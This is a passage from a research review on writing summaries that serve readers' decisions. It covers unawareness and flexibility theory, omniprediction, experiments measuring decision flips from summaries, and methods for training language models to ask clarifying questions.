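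In this theory, a state is a full list of what each act would lead to. If the acts are buying and renting, and the consequences are being content and being out of pocket, there are 2² = 4 states. If the buyer discovers a third act, buying the house and letting it out, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two according to how the letting would turn out. If they instead discover a third consequence, such as owning a house that no insurer will cover, there are 3² = 9 states.

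Before the discovery, the buyer's probabilities cover the four states and add up to 1. None of the four involves letting, so the buyer gives letting no probability at all, not even zero. People give a probability of zero to an outcome they have considered and ruled out. In Karni and Vierø's example, Columbus could weigh up sinking, turning back or reaching India, but he could not have considered finding a new continent.

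When someone discovers a new possibility, the theory requires the old ones to keep their relative odds. If a buyer gave two outcomes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, then discovers a third and gives it 0.1, the first two should become 0.63 and 0.27. This reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, in which new information only removes possibilities. But the theory does not explain where the 0.1 comes from. Karni and Vierø reply that the standard theory does not explain where a person's first probabilities come from either.

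Asking "What are you deciding?" cannot bring out an option the reader hasn't thought of. The value-of-information formula has the same gap if the assistant takes its possible answers from what readers can report. A house buyer who hasn't considered letting will sincerely answer no even to "Might you use the house for anything else?" "Might you ever let it out?" does work, but it does so by introducing the option, so the assistant has to think of letting first. This question is a small piece of intent discovery, and the reader may need time before they can give a useful answer.

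A reader may also know the goal and the facts but miss the connection between them. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. If asked their purpose, the doctors would have said they wanted their patients to recover. They would never have asked about the bowls, but an assistant that knew their purpose and the link between standing water and yellow fever could have mentioned them.

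In a later paper, Karni and Vierø (2016) model someone who believes they may discover consequences they cannot now imagine, and who has a view on how likely that is and how good or bad it would be. A reader like this could truthfully say, "I may need this for something I can't foresee." The assistant would not learn which fact to add, but it would have a reason to write a longer summary or keep the full report within reach.

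### Leaving room for a later decision

Economists study the wish to keep options open by looking at how people choose among menus, or sets of options. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) describes a person who chooses a menu now and a single option from it later. Someone unsure what they will want tonight may strictly prefer a restaurant that serves both steak and salad to a steakhouse and also to a salad bar. A person who already knew they would want steak would not have this preference, because the steakhouse would suit them just as well.

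Kreps starts from the assumption that a larger set is always at least as good as any part of it. With a further consistency condition, people with such preferences choose as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. The value they place on a menu M can be written as

V(M) = Σ max U(a, s)

where s is a possible future taste, the maximum runs over the options a in the menu, and the sum runs over the tastes. An extra option adds value if it would be the best one under at least one of them.

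A summary that reports both the foundation and the heating is like the restaurant with both dishes, except that the second fact takes effort to read. Suppose a reader truthfully says "buying" but will, with probability q, later have to decide whether to let the house out. If letting has the same stakes as accepting the house, a reader who knows about the heating gains 7 on average from the later decision, and one who doesn't know leaves the house unlet and gets 0. The short summary, which reports only the foundation, is worth 7. If reading the second fact takes effort r, the longer summary is worth 7 + 7q − r, so it is better when 7q exceeds r. For example, if r is 1.4, q has to be above 0.2.

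The assistant can estimate q from what earlier buyers did, even if this buyer has never thought of letting. Kreps's theory is based on the tastes that the chooser already foresees. A buyer who hasn't thought of letting would see no point in the extra sentence and, if asked, would choose the shorter summary.

Two changes to the example move the limit on q in opposite directions. If the owner rereads the short summary, assumes the heating is fine because it isn't mentioned, and lets the house, the later decision brings −2 instead of 0. The second fact is then worth 9q, so the longer summary is worthwhile once q exceeds about 0.16. But if the owner realizes that something is missing and can return to the full report for an effort of 2, the second fact saves only that effort. It is then worth 2q, and q has to exceed 0.7. If going back takes an effort of 1, the second fact is worth at most 1,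 which never justifies the longer summary's 1.4.

Access to the source matters more when there are more findings. Suppose that 30 other findings each bear on a different later decision, and that each decision arises independently with probability 0.05. Each finding is worth 7 × 0.05 = 0.35, well below its reading burden of 1.4, so the summary should omit all 30. Yet there is a 79% chance that at least one of those decisions arises. Even the best summary at the time of writing will therefore probably turn out to lack something its reader needs. Adding sentences one at a time is a poor remedy, whereas a link to the inspector's report, with a note that the summary covers only what matters for buying, takes almost no effort to read. Field evidence is needed to establish how often people reuse summaries and what happens when they do.

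### One forecast for every reader

Omniprediction produces one forecast that everyone can use, without asking what each person is deciding. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for machine learning, where designers normally train a predictor to minimize one loss function, a rule that scores how bad each action is under each outcome. The paper's example is a predictor for an infectious disease. The same forecast has to help decide whether someone may go for a stroll and whether they may work in a nursing home, and treatments not yet invented will bring risks that nobody can specify during training.

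In the house example, suppose a forecaster gives the probability p that the foundation will fail. A family that gains 10 from a sound house and loses 30 on a failing one should buy if 10(1 − p) − 30p is positive, which means p is below 0.25. A builder who also gains 10 from a sound house, but loses only 10 on a failing one because he can repair it cheaply, should buy if p is below 0.5. If the forecast is 0.3, the family declines and the builder buys, and the forecaster did not have to ask either of them anything.

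This works only if people can take the forecast at face value. A forecaster is calibrated if, of the houses given a 30% chance of failure, 30% do fail. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who says 40% when the true frequency is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing by this, because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the true frequency. The builder would lose nothing either, but the family would turn down houses with a 20% risk, each of which would have brought it 2 on average. Calibration protects every user, even if the forecaster does not know their threshold.

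According to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025), users of a perfectly calibrated forecast will have the average loss it led them to expect, and they could not have done better by responding to the same forecasts in any other way. Nobody can fully check this in practice, because no finite sample is enough to estimate the worst loss from miscalibration over all decisions and all ways of adjusting the forecasts.

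Calibration is not enough by itself. If 30% of foundations fail, a forecaster who says 30% for every house is calibrated but helps nobody to choose between two houses. An omnipredictor must also compete with other ways of deciding. In the form given by Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, the guarantee is that for every loss function ℓ in a chosen class L,

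E[ℓ(k(p(x)), y)] ≤ min E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε

Here x is what the forecaster knows about a house, y is the outcome (1 if the foundation fails and 0 if it does not), and p(x) is the forecast. The rule k picks the action that would be best for this ℓ if the forecast were the true probability. On the right, h ranges over a fixed set H of alternative decision rules, and ε is a small allowance. In words, each user who acts on the shared forecast does nearly as well, on average, as they would with the best rule in H for their own stakes.

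*Omnipredictors* showed that a forecast meets this standard for a wide class of convex loss functions if it is calibrated both overall and within many overlapping groups, such as old houses and houses on clay. Okoroafor and colleagues found that learning such a predictor takes hardly more data than learning to minimize a single loss. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, extended the guarantee to users who each care about a different group of cases, such as doctors and actuaries concerned with different patients. The designer still has to specify the possible losses, groups and rival rules in advance, but doesn't need to know which of them any user will choose.

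The guarantee compares users' results with those they would get from the rules in H, so it is weak if those rules are poor. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that an omnipredictor need not be accurate in expectation, so its average forecast can differ from how often the outcome occurs.

Omniprediction has a clear advantage over asking when nobody foresaw the decision. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) gives as its motivation that the same predictions inform many decisions, and that the losses may be unknown at training time. For example, a family that used a forecast when buying a house can reuse it later to decide whether to insure the foundation.

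But the new decision has to depend on the same outcome. The tenant's loss depends on the heating, so it is not a function of the action and y, and no rule k can extract the state of the heating from a forecast about the foundation. Choosing which fact a one-sentence summary should mention amounts to choosing y, which the theory takes as given. Redefining y as "this house suits the reader" does not help, because the forecaster would then need to know who the reader is.

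A forecaster could instead give one prediction that serves many decisions, but it would be longer. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) examines what a prediction has to convey to serve a whole class of losses. For a yes-or-no outcome, one number is enough. For an outcome that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as a shop's demand for an item, the count depends on the allowed error, ε. It grows roughly as 1/ε if losses only have to change smoothly, and as 1/ε^(2/3) if they are also convex. At ε = 0.001, that is on the order of 1,000 numbers in the first case and 100 in the second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

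More categories also require more information. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies predictors that first condense the information about a case into weighted sums. It proves that one sum is enough for a yes-or-no outcome, while K possible outcomes can require as many as K − 1. The foundation and the heating together have four possible outcomes. Ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024, and a full forecast of their combinations takes 1,023 numbers. If each reader cares about only one finding, ten separate probabilities are enough, but the writer of a one-sentence summary still has to choose among them.

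Omniprediction can still reduce the number of questions an assistant has to ask. The assistant needs to know how much a buyer can afford to lose before it writes "The foundation is an acceptable risk", but not before it writes "The foundation has a 30% chance of failing". Either way, it has to ask or guess whether the buyer needs to hear about the foundation or the heating.

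## Experiments that judge summaries by the decisions they lead to

In the house example, an assistant that was told what the reader had to decide always reported the right fact. A real summarizer may be told this and still leave out what matters. Some experiments therefore fix one decision, vary how a program writes the summary, and record what readers decide. If a summarizer does better when told what readers have to decide, that improvement is the most it could gain by asking them, because their answers can at best reveal the same information.

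### Choosing sentences that preserve a prediction

Hsu and Tan designed their method, DecSum, for readers who want to predict a restaurant's rating on the review site Yelp after 50 reviews, using only its first ten. They first trained a language model on about 11,600 restaurants to make this prediction. For a new restaurant, DecSum then builds a summary from the reviews' own sentences, adding one at a time to keep this loss as low as possible:

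L = α log |f(S) − f(X)| + β log W(S, X) + γ R(S)

X is the full text of the ten reviews, S is the set of chosen sentences, and f is the rating the model predicts from a text. The first term is low when the model predicts nearly the same rating from the summary as from all ten reviews. W compares the ratings the model predicts from individual sentences, and is low when the summary and the reviews have a similar mix of good and bad signs. R measures how much the chosen sentences repeat each other, and α, β and γ are weights.

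A model trained on outcomes can find relevant facts that a reader would not think to ask for. In Hsu and Tan's example of pancreatic cancer, it might learn to include the patient's smoking history, while a summary built around the query might collect every sentence that mentions the pancreas.

The model's predictions from DecSum's summaries were almost identical to its predictions from the full reviews, with a mean squared difference of 0.0005. For PreSumm, a general summarizer that does not take the decision into account, the difference was 0.34. But DecSum chose its sentences using the same model, so its selection method largely guarantees the close match.

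Hsu and Tan ran a more independent test with people. They showed crowdworkers summaries of about 50 tokens (a few dozen words) for two restaurants in the same city. The restaurants had the same average rating over their first ten reviews, but their averages after 50 reviews differed by at least one star. The crowdworkers guessed which restaurant would have the higher rating after 50 reviews. They were right 54.7% of the time with DecSum, 50.7% with randomly chosen sentences and 49.7% with PreSumm. Only the DecSum result was statistically distinguishable from random guessing.

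This is a small gain. With three guesses on each of 200 pairs, a gap as large as the one between DecSum and PreSumm would arise by chance about one time in twelve. Given DecSum's summaries, the model picked the right restaurant in 85.5% of the same pairs, so the summaries contained far more useful information than people got from them. Hsu and Tan did not test people on the full reviews, because participants in pilot studies found them overwhelming.

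DecSum also used a model trained on thousands of past cases with known outcomes, from which it could learn what predicts a later rating. An assistant told only "I'm deciding which restaurant to invest in" has to judge that for itself. Even a trained model does not guarantee useful summaries. Hsu and Tan also tested integrated gradients, a technique that picks the sentences that contributed most to the same model's prediction, and people who read those summaries were right only 48.8% of the time.

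Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, tested summaries of stock market news this way. Three experienced investors and three language models chose trades using only a daily digest, written either by journalists or by the language model GPT-4o. A prediction counted as right only if the share price moved by about half a percent or more in the predicted direction. The investors were right 34% to 40% of the time with the journalists' morning briefs and 40% to 49% of the time with GPT-4o's digests. Neither the investors nor the models consistently beat chance using summaries alone. Both kinds of digest were written for investors, so the comparison does not measure how much it helps a writer to learn what the reader needs to decide.

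### Counting decision flips

Lee and colleagues counted decision flips using two language models as readers, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading a company document, each model gives probabilities that the company's shares will return less than −5% over the next quarter (bear), more than +5% (bull), or something in between (neutral). Each model reads each text three times, and the researchers average the probabilities.

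They count a flip when the most probable label after reading the summary differs from the one after reading the source. *Total variation distance* measures how far the probabilities move, whether or not the label changes:

d = ½ Σ |p_c(v) − p_s(v)|

Here p_s(v) is the probability of label v after reading the source, p_c(v) is its probability after reading the summary, and Σ sums over the three labels. Suppose the probabilities of bear, neutral and bull are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 from the source, and 0.2, 0.45 and 0.35 from the summary. The distance is 0.15, and the decision flips from bull to neutral. A change from 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 gives a larger distance, 0.2, but the decision stays bull.

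A language model can also reach a different decision when it reads the same text twice. To measure how often this happens, Lee and colleagues had both models read the full documents again. The documents were 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors, all from large US companies in fiscal 2025. Each summary had 20 bullet points and was about 4% to 5% as long as its source.

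| What the model reads | Flips, filings | Flips, calls | Distance, filings | Distance, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% | 0.153 | 0.128 |
| A summary written to keep caveats | 21.2% | 22.1% | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| The better of two such summaries, chosen by an audit | 19.5% | 19.9% | 0.096 | 0.106 |

Ordinary summaries therefore flipped about 25 more decisions per hundred filings than rereading did, and 19 more per hundred calls. Lee and colleagues also varied summary length from 5 to 40 bullet points on a subset of 150 documents, and flips stayed well above the rereading rate even at 40. When two language models summarized the same document, their summaries led to different decisions about a quarter of the time.

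To find out what the summaries left out, Lee and colleagues used a language model to split the filings into single facts and label each one. "Headline" facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in sales. "Context" facts affect how to read a headline, such as the fact that the rise came from a one-time order. The rest are boilerplate. Context facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the ordinary summaries.

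Lee and colleagues then added some of the missing facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision. Adding context facts restored the original decision in 37% of the flipped filings. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16% to 19%, so the recovery was not only due to extra text or another reading. For earnings calls, context facts restored 33% of the flipped decisions, and the other facts restored 19% to 27%. Missing context is probably one cause of the flips, but most decisions stayed flipped after context facts were added.

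### What the summarizer knew about the decision

The instruction for the ordinary summaries includes the company's name, the type of document and a request for "the 20 most material facts". It does not mention an investor, a decision or the three labels, though a language model might infer that an investor would read a company filing.

For the summaries with caveats, Lee and colleagues told the summarizer to keep comparisons, qualifications and offsetting evidence. They also told it that a decision model would make a bear, neutral or bull judgment from the bullet points alone, and asked for a summary that would lead to the same judgment as the source. The fall in flips on filings from 31.5% to 21.2% could therefore come from naming the decision, from the advice about caveats, or from both. Naming the decision without the advice about caveats would separate the two effects, but they did not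 test this.

For filings, the two changes together removed about 42% of the flips that rereading could not explain. For earnings calls, they removed about 15%, and the confidence intervals for both decision models include zero. Lee and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller because calls are shorter, so ordinary summaries already kept most of the context.

Asking readers about their decision could not have removed the remaining flips in this setting, because the summarizer already knew exactly which judgment the reader would make. Its summaries still flipped 21.2% of decisions on filings, three times the rate for rereading. A better summarizer or a longer summary might remove those flips.

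Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the flips further by checking summaries against the source. Two language models each write a summary with caveats. An AI agent then finds points on which the summaries disagree, searches the source for the relevant passages, and chooses the summary that overstates less. In a Lockheed Martin earnings call, management described a missile-defense project called Golden Dome as an opportunity it could not yet quantify. One summary presented the project as a main source of new growth, which led the decision model to choose bull. The agent picked the other summary, which kept the qualification and led the model to choose neutral, as it had from the full transcript.

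This audit reduced flips to 19.5% on filings and 19.9% on calls. The improvement over a single summary with caveats is too small to distinguish from chance. On calls, though, the agent did better than a random choice between the same two summaries (18.5% flips against 22.2%).

A summary that flips a decision can also improve it. Lee and colleagues tested summaries in a commercial product that predicts share returns, and measured how well the predicted ranking of shares matched the actual one. The correlation was about 13% lower with ordinary summaries than with the full documents, but 8.3% higher with audited summaries. The audited summaries may have helped by removing distractions.

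Knowing what the reader must decide helps a summarizer less when an ordinary summary already covers what the reader needs. In *DistillNote*, Boll, Boll and colleagues (2025) had language models summarize hospital admission notes. The prompts asked for information relevant to diagnosis, treatment and risk but did not mention heart failure. Other models then judged from the summaries whether each patient had heart failure. They ranked a random patient with heart failure above a random patient without it about 94% of the time with the full notes, which averaged 412 words, 93% with 262-word summaries, and 90% with 87-word summaries.

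Telling the summarizer to look for heart failure could therefore have improved the result by at most about four percentage points. But the instruction had already made clear that the reader was making medical decisions. Boll and colleagues had also trained the judging models on tens of thousands of similar summaries, so those models could learn to use faint clues that a doctor might miss. A summarizer given an inspector's report and told only that the reader is interested in the house knows much less about what the reader needs to decide.

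### Testing whether a reader can answer from the summary alone

Sometimes the summarizer knows the reader's question but not the decision behind it. *Characterizing Prompt Compression Methods for Long Context Inference* (2024) divides methods for shortening text into "query-aware" ones, which shorten it differently for each question, and "query-agnostic" ones, which shorten it once for all questions. Query-agnostic methods remove redundant language. That may be enough to halve an inspector's report, but reducing it to one sentence requires dropping findings.

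In the method of Spinoso-Di Piano and Cheung, a language model first answers the user's question from the full document. A summarizer then writes ten candidate summaries, and the researchers calculate how likely the same language model, standing in for the reader, would be to give that answer if it had only the summary. The score of a candidate is

score = P(summary | document, question)^(1−λ) × P(answer | summary, question)^λ

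The first probability is how likely the summarizer was to write this summary, and the second is how likely the simulated reader is to reach the answer. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the reader's probability counts.

When only the reader's answer counted (λ = 1), the chosen summary was often worse than one picked at random. Spinoso-Di Piano and Cheung judged quality mainly by similarity to human-written summaries, which contain more than the answer. With λ at its best value, the method beat random choice in 80% of comparisons, while choosing by the summarizer's own probabilities did so in only 40%. The improvements were mostly around 1% or 2%, and the experiments involved no human readers.

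The score gives a summary no credit for facts that the user needs but did not ask about, such as the cost of repairing a foundation. If the answer from the full document is wrong, the method favors summaries that lead the reader to the same mistake.

Later methods use sets of questions instead of one. In *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025), a language model rewrites its summary after learning which quiz questions it could not answer correctly. *MaxIM* (2026) has a fixed model use a summary to answer multiple-choice questions about a scientific paper. A correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses a third of a point, and saying that the summary lacks the information scores 0. With four possible answers, blind guessing also averages 0.

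This scoring separates omissions a reader notices from omissions that lead the reader to a wrong conclusion. But a high score is useful to a particular reader only if the questions resemble that reader's own, so whoever writes the questions has to guess what an unknown reader will want to know.

### When the reader's role slants the summary

An assistant that learns who the reader is may write what that person would like to read. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two language models summarize 200 decisions of Switzerland's highest court for different legal roles. The roles were judge, prosecutor and defense attorney in criminal cases, and judge and an attorney for each side in private disputes. Another version of the prompt asked for a summary without specifying a role.

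Summaries for attorneys contained fewer of the facts in the judgment than summaries for judges or with no role specified, though they were not shorter. In criminal cases, OpenAI's o1 model wrote an average of 670 words for a defense attorney and 337 when no role was specified. Three people with Swiss legal training rated summaries of ten cases and found the same pattern. They judged all of o1's summaries for defense attorneys to favor the defense, compared with fewer than 20% of its summaries for prosecutors.

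The instructions explain much of this. The models were told to give attorneys the arguments that support the client and replies to likely counterarguments, but to give prosecutors both incriminating and exculpatory facts. The models were therefore following instructions when they argued for one side. The experiment does not show what they would do if someone only mentioned being a defense attorney.

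The slant also hardly appears in which facts the summaries include. Cho and colleagues took the share of facts favorable to the defense that were included and subtracted the share of unfavorable ones, so a positive score means a tilt toward the defense. Summaries for defense attorneys scored 0.012 or 0.041, depending on which language model classified the facts. Summaries with no role scored slightly higher, at 0.047 and 0.048. The human raters may have responded to how the summaries presented the arguments rather than to which facts they contained.

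Even so, the study illustrates why an assistant should ask about the decision as well as the role. A defense attorney preparing a speech wants the strongest arguments for the client. When deciding whether to advise an appeal, the same attorney needs the arguments that defeated a similar client at least as much. Similarly, a buyer's love for a house is no reason for the assistant to play down problems with the foundation.

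### Model readers and human readers

Most of these experiments use language models as decision-makers because models are cheap and can read the same document many times. But people and models can respond differently to the same summary. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, all three models predicted overnight share prices best from the journalists' closing reports, while all three people did best with a version by GPT-4o. A developer who used models to choose between the reports would have picked the wrong ones for these people.

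In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared the decisions that medical students and four language models made from 100 written medical cases and from summaries based on them. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient in a conversation about each case, then summarized the patient's answers. The students and models decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed tests or other resources. With the summaries, students recommended managing at home over 30% more often than with the original cases, and tests or other resources 20% less often. The models' average recommendations stayed about the same.

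Experiments that use only models may therefore underestimate how much summaries change human decisions. The size of the difference is uncertain, partly because some information may have been lost from the conversations before GPT-4 summarized them. In the study's other cases, the models almost never recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended tests or other resources. If they did the same here, their decisions would have varied little.

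### One decision at a time

All the readers in each experiment face the same kind of decision, such as predicting a rating or a share price, so nobody has to ask them about it. To measure the value of asking, an experiment would need readers with different decisions, like the buyer and the tenant. Researchers would have to write a summary for each reader and test every summary on every decision because, by Blackwell's theorem, a summary that is better for one decision may be worse for another.

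Some studies produce several versions of a summary but don't judge them by the decisions they lead to. The reader-centered evaluation in *Information Satisfaction* includes a test in which a language model rewrites a summary for a different audience at about the same length. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had three language models summarize 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. An automatic check scored whether the trial records supported each summary. A version for patients could score perfectly and still omit the result that an insurer needs to decide whether to pay for the treatment.

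## Experiments with simulated users: whether models ask, and how they are taught to

In the experiments on decision flips, researchers told the summarizer what the reader had to decide. An assistant in ordinary use has to find this out, and tests published in 2026 show that language models rarely try. Developers can train them to ask, but a training run can take tens of thousands of practice conversations, so developers nearly always use simulated users instead of people.

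### Whether models ask

Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 short factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When the models had to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most recognized roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they only had to respond, they nearly always answered, and even the models that asked the most clarifying questions did so in only about 5% of responses to ambiguous questions.

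These figures probably overstate how well the models detect ambiguity. Most of them also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labeled every question ambiguous would catch all the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake, correctly labeling about 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. All ten models are old, with the newest from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

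Su and Cardie then gave the models Wikipedia passages relevant to each question. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked even less often. Someone who requests a summary usually supplies a document, which may likewise make the request look complete.

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests that lack information. To build their test, VagueBench, they selected 4,930 complete requests from about 100,000 that users had sent to a commercial assistant. They used language models to list what each user wanted done (the intent) and how (the details), then removed information in two steps. For example, one request asks for an article to be summarized in five bullet points about its economic implications. With the intent hidden, it begins "Work on this article" but still mentions the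 bullet points and the economic focus. With the details hidden too, it becomes "Help me work on this article."

The seven models asked a question for at most 9% of the requests that hid only the intent, and at most 11% of those that also hid details. Larger models did not consistently ask more often.

Even the complete request about the article leaves out what the reader has to decide, so a model could get a perfect score by recovering the summary, the five bullet points and the economic focus without learning whether the reader is choosing shares or setting a tariff. Models rarely ask about the gaps in VagueBench, even though these are easier to notice than a missing decision.

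### Whether they ask for the right things

A model that asks questions may still ask too few. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* measures this with MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Most of the problems have a known *k*, the smallest number of missing facts that is always enough to settle the answer. For example, suppose an animal that can swim must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills is enough if it is a shark, but otherwise the model may also need to ask whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers, so *k* is 3.

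In the logic problems, models almost always recognized that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, they guessed too few more than four times as often as too many. No model picked exactly the right facts in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of problems with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only modestly.

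The test also records whether the model had obtained enough information to determine the answer, separately from whether it answered correctly. This matters because a model can guess correctly without asking good questions. On an earlier medical test, a mid-sized model answered 60% to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete description alone.

Ending the questions too early would be a serious fault in a summarizer, because a reply such as "I am deciding whether to buy" covers only part of the decision. A poor first question does less damage. In the logic problems, models that asked a poor first question but a good second one obtained enough information almost as often as when their first question was good. The gap was at most five percentage points for 12 of 14 models.

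Models also often got more of the necessary facts when they asked questions over several turns than when they asked the same number at once. In medical problems based on diagnostic guidelines, asking in the wrong order reduced accuracy even when the model eventually got all the facts it needed. A summarizer has a similar reason to ask whether someone is buying before asking about their repair budget. But the test treats every question as equally burdensome, so it cannot show when a reader would prefer the summary to another question.

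Asking can also make results worse. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tests models on identifying goals that a person has left unstated. In one example, a bank customer tells a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the checking account and causes an overdraft. The experiments used 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks or directing a rover. Each model saw some of the person's goals and a plan based on the person's mistaken understanding of the situation, and had to name all the goals.

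None of the models asked anything unprompted, but that may be because the prompt told them to name the goals. The researchers then had the models write questions, which were answered by another language model that knew the goals. With the answers, Gemma-4-26B named exactly the right goals in 42% of the block problems, up from 13%. But Qwen3.5-27B's rate on the rover problems fell from 52% to 37%. Across all five kinds of problem, the share of Qwen's answers that included goals the person did not have rose from 11% to 36%.

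Part of the decline came from the simulated person, whose answers sometimes included false statements. In one case it wrongly said that the list of goals the model had already seen was complete. Sikes and Sreedharan did not count these errors, so their results do not show how much of the decline came from bad answers and how much from the models' use of good ones.

### Training on what a question leads to

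The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to ask when something is missing. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions in response to about 47% of the vaguest requests when given such an instruction, up from 2% without it. But it also asked in response to about 43% of the complete requests, so the instruction hardly taught it when to ask.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that ordinary training discourages models from asking questions. Developers have people choose among several possible responses to a message, then train the model on the preferred ones. A question looks less helpful than a confident answer because the person choosing never sees what the question would have led to.

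Their method continues the conversation before judging the response. For each ambiguous request, it creates one simulated user for every answer someone might have wanted. If the model asks a question, each user replies and the model then answers. The response's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. In the house example, "The heating is sound" serves one of two readers and scores ½, while "Are you buying or renting?" can serve both and scores 1. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

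This training improved F1, which combines correctness and completeness, by 4% to 5% over standard preference training in three small models. Each possible meaning has its own simulated user, however rare it is, so unusual readers count for more than they would in an average over real users. The simulated user sees the wanted answer before replying, and the method discards replies that reveal it.

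Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had already applied the idea to longer conversations. GPT-4 receives an everyday request and a description of an invented user, and writes an ideal response. The model in training sees only the request. It holds ten conversations with a simulated user who has the description, each with up to three questions. The method scores each conversation by

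score(s) = log p(g | t, s)

where t is the request, s is the conversation, g is the ideal response, and p is the probability that the original, untrained model would write g after that conversation. The researchers train the model on the conversation with the highest score and repeat the process. If the ideal summary for a tenant is about the heating, a conversation that reveals the tenant is renting will make that summary more probable and so score well.

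After two rounds, a language model judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original's on 72% of tasks. But the ideal responses also became more probable, though to a lesser extent, when the simulated user answered as a different person, so some of the improvement came from information that would suit many users. Andukuri and colleagues also found that a model trained only on questions became worse at giving answers, which they prevented by including the model's own final responses in the training.

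STaR-GATE learns only from the best conversation, so it doesn't train the model to avoid useless questions. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) instead trains on pairs of conversations, making the model more likely to ask the questions in the best one and less likely to ask those in the worst. It uses the two final responses in the same way. The trained model's responses beat the untrained model's in 83% of comparisons, against 74% for STaR-GATE. The judge, GPT-4, favored whichever response came first, so Dou and Liu averaged the results over both orders. The trained model won 90% of comparisons when its response came first and 76% when it came second, a 14-point gap that is larger than the 9-point gap between the two methods.

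*TO-GATE* also shows that better questions do not guarantee better responses. Late in training, the conversations kept making the ideal responses more probable, but the model's own responses stopped improving.

*CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how a conversation might continue after each response. It broadened the measure of success by rewarding efficient and engaging conversations as well as good task results, so a question that wastes the user's time can lower the reward even if it leads to a good document.

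DialogGRPO, a training method from Zhang and colleagues, rewards each question separately. At each point in a practice conversation, a strong model that can see the hidden information proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. Each question's reward depends on how much information it brings immediately and on the quality of the final answers it can lead to. The model being trained learns to favor questions with higher rewards than the alternatives at the same point. After training, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions about 91% of the vaguest requests and 5% of the complete ones.

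The answers improved too, though probably not only because of the questions. On requests missing only the intent, a score for covering what the user wanted rose from 0.49 to 0.64. But it rose about as much, from 0.58 to 0.74, on complete requests, where the model rarely asked questions. The effect of asking is clearer on the vaguest requests, where the score rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

### Asking before a long report

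The training method closest to the summary problem is for "deep research" agents, which may spend half an hour reading web pages before they write a long report. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product manager who requests a report about such agents but cares only about commercial products. The agent has to select from far more material than it can use, without knowing the reader.

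*IntentRL* trains a small model to question the user before the research begins. The researchers started with 50 research tasks that came with criteria for grading the reports. They removed explicit requirements from each request and treated them as hidden intents, then added requirements from the grading criteria that depend on the user's preferred focus. They arranged questions about these intents in a graph, so that a question comes up only after any question it depends on, and used the graph to generate 2,347 turns of practice dialogue.

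Training on this fixed dialogue rewards the model for asking questions that resemble a hidden intent. A further stage adds conversations in which a simulated user responds to the model's questions, and it penalizes repeated or irrelevant questions. The model also gets a full score for format if it asks one thing at a time, half if it asks two, and zero if it asks more.

Luo and colleagues passed the clarified requests to four commercial research agents and graded the reports on 50 tasks that they had not used in training.

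| Research agent | No questions | The agent's own questions | *IntentRL*'s questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.4 | 40.7 | 43.7 |
| Gemini | 39.4 | not tested | 45.3 |
| OpenAI | 36.6 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Tavily | 39.4 | not tested | 42.1 |

Some of this improvement was likely because the hidden intents came partly from the grading criteria, and a good question led the simulated user to reveal what the grader would look for. On a second set of tasks, mostly from different fields, the improvements were smaller, about two or three points on a similar scale.

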